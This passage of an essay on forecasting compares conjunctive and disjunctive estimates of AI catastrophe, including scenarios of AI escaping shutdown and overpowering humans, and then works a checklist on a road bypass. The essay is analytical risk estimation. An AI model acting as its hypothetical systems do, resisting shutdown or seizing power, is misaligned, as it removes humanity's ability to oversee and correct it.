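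Bentham's Bulldog made this choice because each stage gives people another chance to prevent disaster, and he thinks an AI would probably make some failed attempts before it was powerful enough to succeed. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that each estimate assumed the earlier failures had happened. He also distinguished his case from Silver's, in which Trump's early successes made later ones likely. He doesn't think a failure of ordinary training makes the rest of the disaster close to certain.

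Harms replies that calling the estimates conditional doesn't ensure that they change enough. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than it looked, so the better methods are more likely to fail too. If their chance of failure rises from 30% to 60%, the total doubles to 5.2%. If the chance that nobody shuts the AI down also rises to 70%, and the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, the total is about 10%.

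He also objects that the list covers only one way a catastrophe could happen. People could deliberately use a powerful AI to do something terrible, a single rogue system could threaten everyone while most others behaved well, or humans could gradually lose control in competition with machines. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated the risk of misuse separately, at 8%. Adding that to the 2.6% gives roughly 10%, so most of the risk he estimated lies outside the five stages.

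The same disagreement surrounds Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts his six conditions, which must all hold for a catastrophe, with Nate Soares's list of conditions, any one of which would be enough. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees with the report's conclusion that the risk by 2070 is at least 5%, but thinks 5% is much too low. In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*, another reviewer suspects that the framing lowers people's estimates, because asking how a catastrophe would happen invites doubts about each step. The reviewer thinks people would doubt the steps to safety instead if they were asked how the world would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

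Both structures can be right at once, since a good future may require people to avoid every one of several threats, while each threat happens only if several safeguards fail. If there were ten independent threats, each as likely as the 2.6% one, the chance of at least one happening would be 23%. But a forecaster listing threats has to avoid exaggerating each one, as in the example with 20 ways.

Harms himself shows how the list of steps to safety can go wrong. In his example, humanity has to survive superintelligent AI every year for a century, and somebody gives each year a 99% chance of survival because this "feels like a reasonable outside view". That implies a 63% chance of extinction, though nobody had any basis for choosing 99%. But if the danger is greatest in the first few years and falls sharply once people have learned to control the systems, surviving to 2090 is strong evidence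 that humanity will also survive 2093.

### A checklist, worked for a bypass

Suppose England's highways agency has approved a bypass around a town, and a resident wants to forecast whether it will turn out well. She can apply these points in five steps.

1. *Define good enough.* She decides that the bypass is good if its benefits are at least equal to its costs. Her neighbour, who worries about public spending, also wants it on or under budget. Neither of them requires it to open on the promised day, so Flyvbjerg's 0.5% is the answer to a question they aren't asking.

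2. *Name the baseline.* Random arrangements of tarmac are useless here. The obvious baseline is Chapman's 138 schemes, which gives her a 93% chance of success. For the budget, the summary statistic matters. Chapman's schemes had a median overrun of 2.4%, while Flyvbjerg gives an average of 20.4% for roads. A few disasters can raise an average a long way without affecting the median. In a study of 620 Norwegian roads that Chapman cites, the average overrun was 7.9% and the median 2.0%. The median suits the neighbour's yes-or-no question, but the treasurer who has to pay for the overruns should look at the average.

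3. *List what steers the outcome.* Planners reject weak proposals, engineers survey the ground and auditors check the spending. Promoters, on the other hand, gain from understating the cost, and politicians like to open new roads. All of these influences were also present for the earlier schemes, so the record already includes them. She should adjust for them only if something is different this time, such as a new method of estimating costs.

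4. *Estimate the dependence.* The neighbour's standard has two parts, with chances of 42% and 93%. If they were independent, he would have a 39% chance of getting both. However they depend on each other, the chance must lie between 35% and 42%. It is probably near the top of that range, since a road that stays on budget is more likely to be worth its cost. With two components, one of them very likely, it makes little difference. With 20 components it might have been the most important step.

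5. *Update on the record.* Chapman found that costs improved. In the later half of his period, the typical scheme came in 6% *under* budget, so the neighbour should raise his 42% to at least 50%. Then news arrives that the builders have spent their reserve for unexpected costs halfway through the work. Suppose this happens to 60% of schemes that end up over budget and 15% of the others. The news is 2 bits of evidence for an overrun, and the chance of staying on budget falls from 50% to 20%.

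The resident should also allow for the possibility that the record doesn't apply, perhaps because the bypass needs a tunnel through unstable ground. If she gives this a 10% chance, and the road a 50% chance of being worth its cost in that case, her estimate falls from 93% to 89%. As Ord and colleagues point out, the correction is small when the original estimate is moderate. If she had started from the tiny probability she would get by counting the ways to arrange the tarmac, almost all of her final estimate would have come from the correction.
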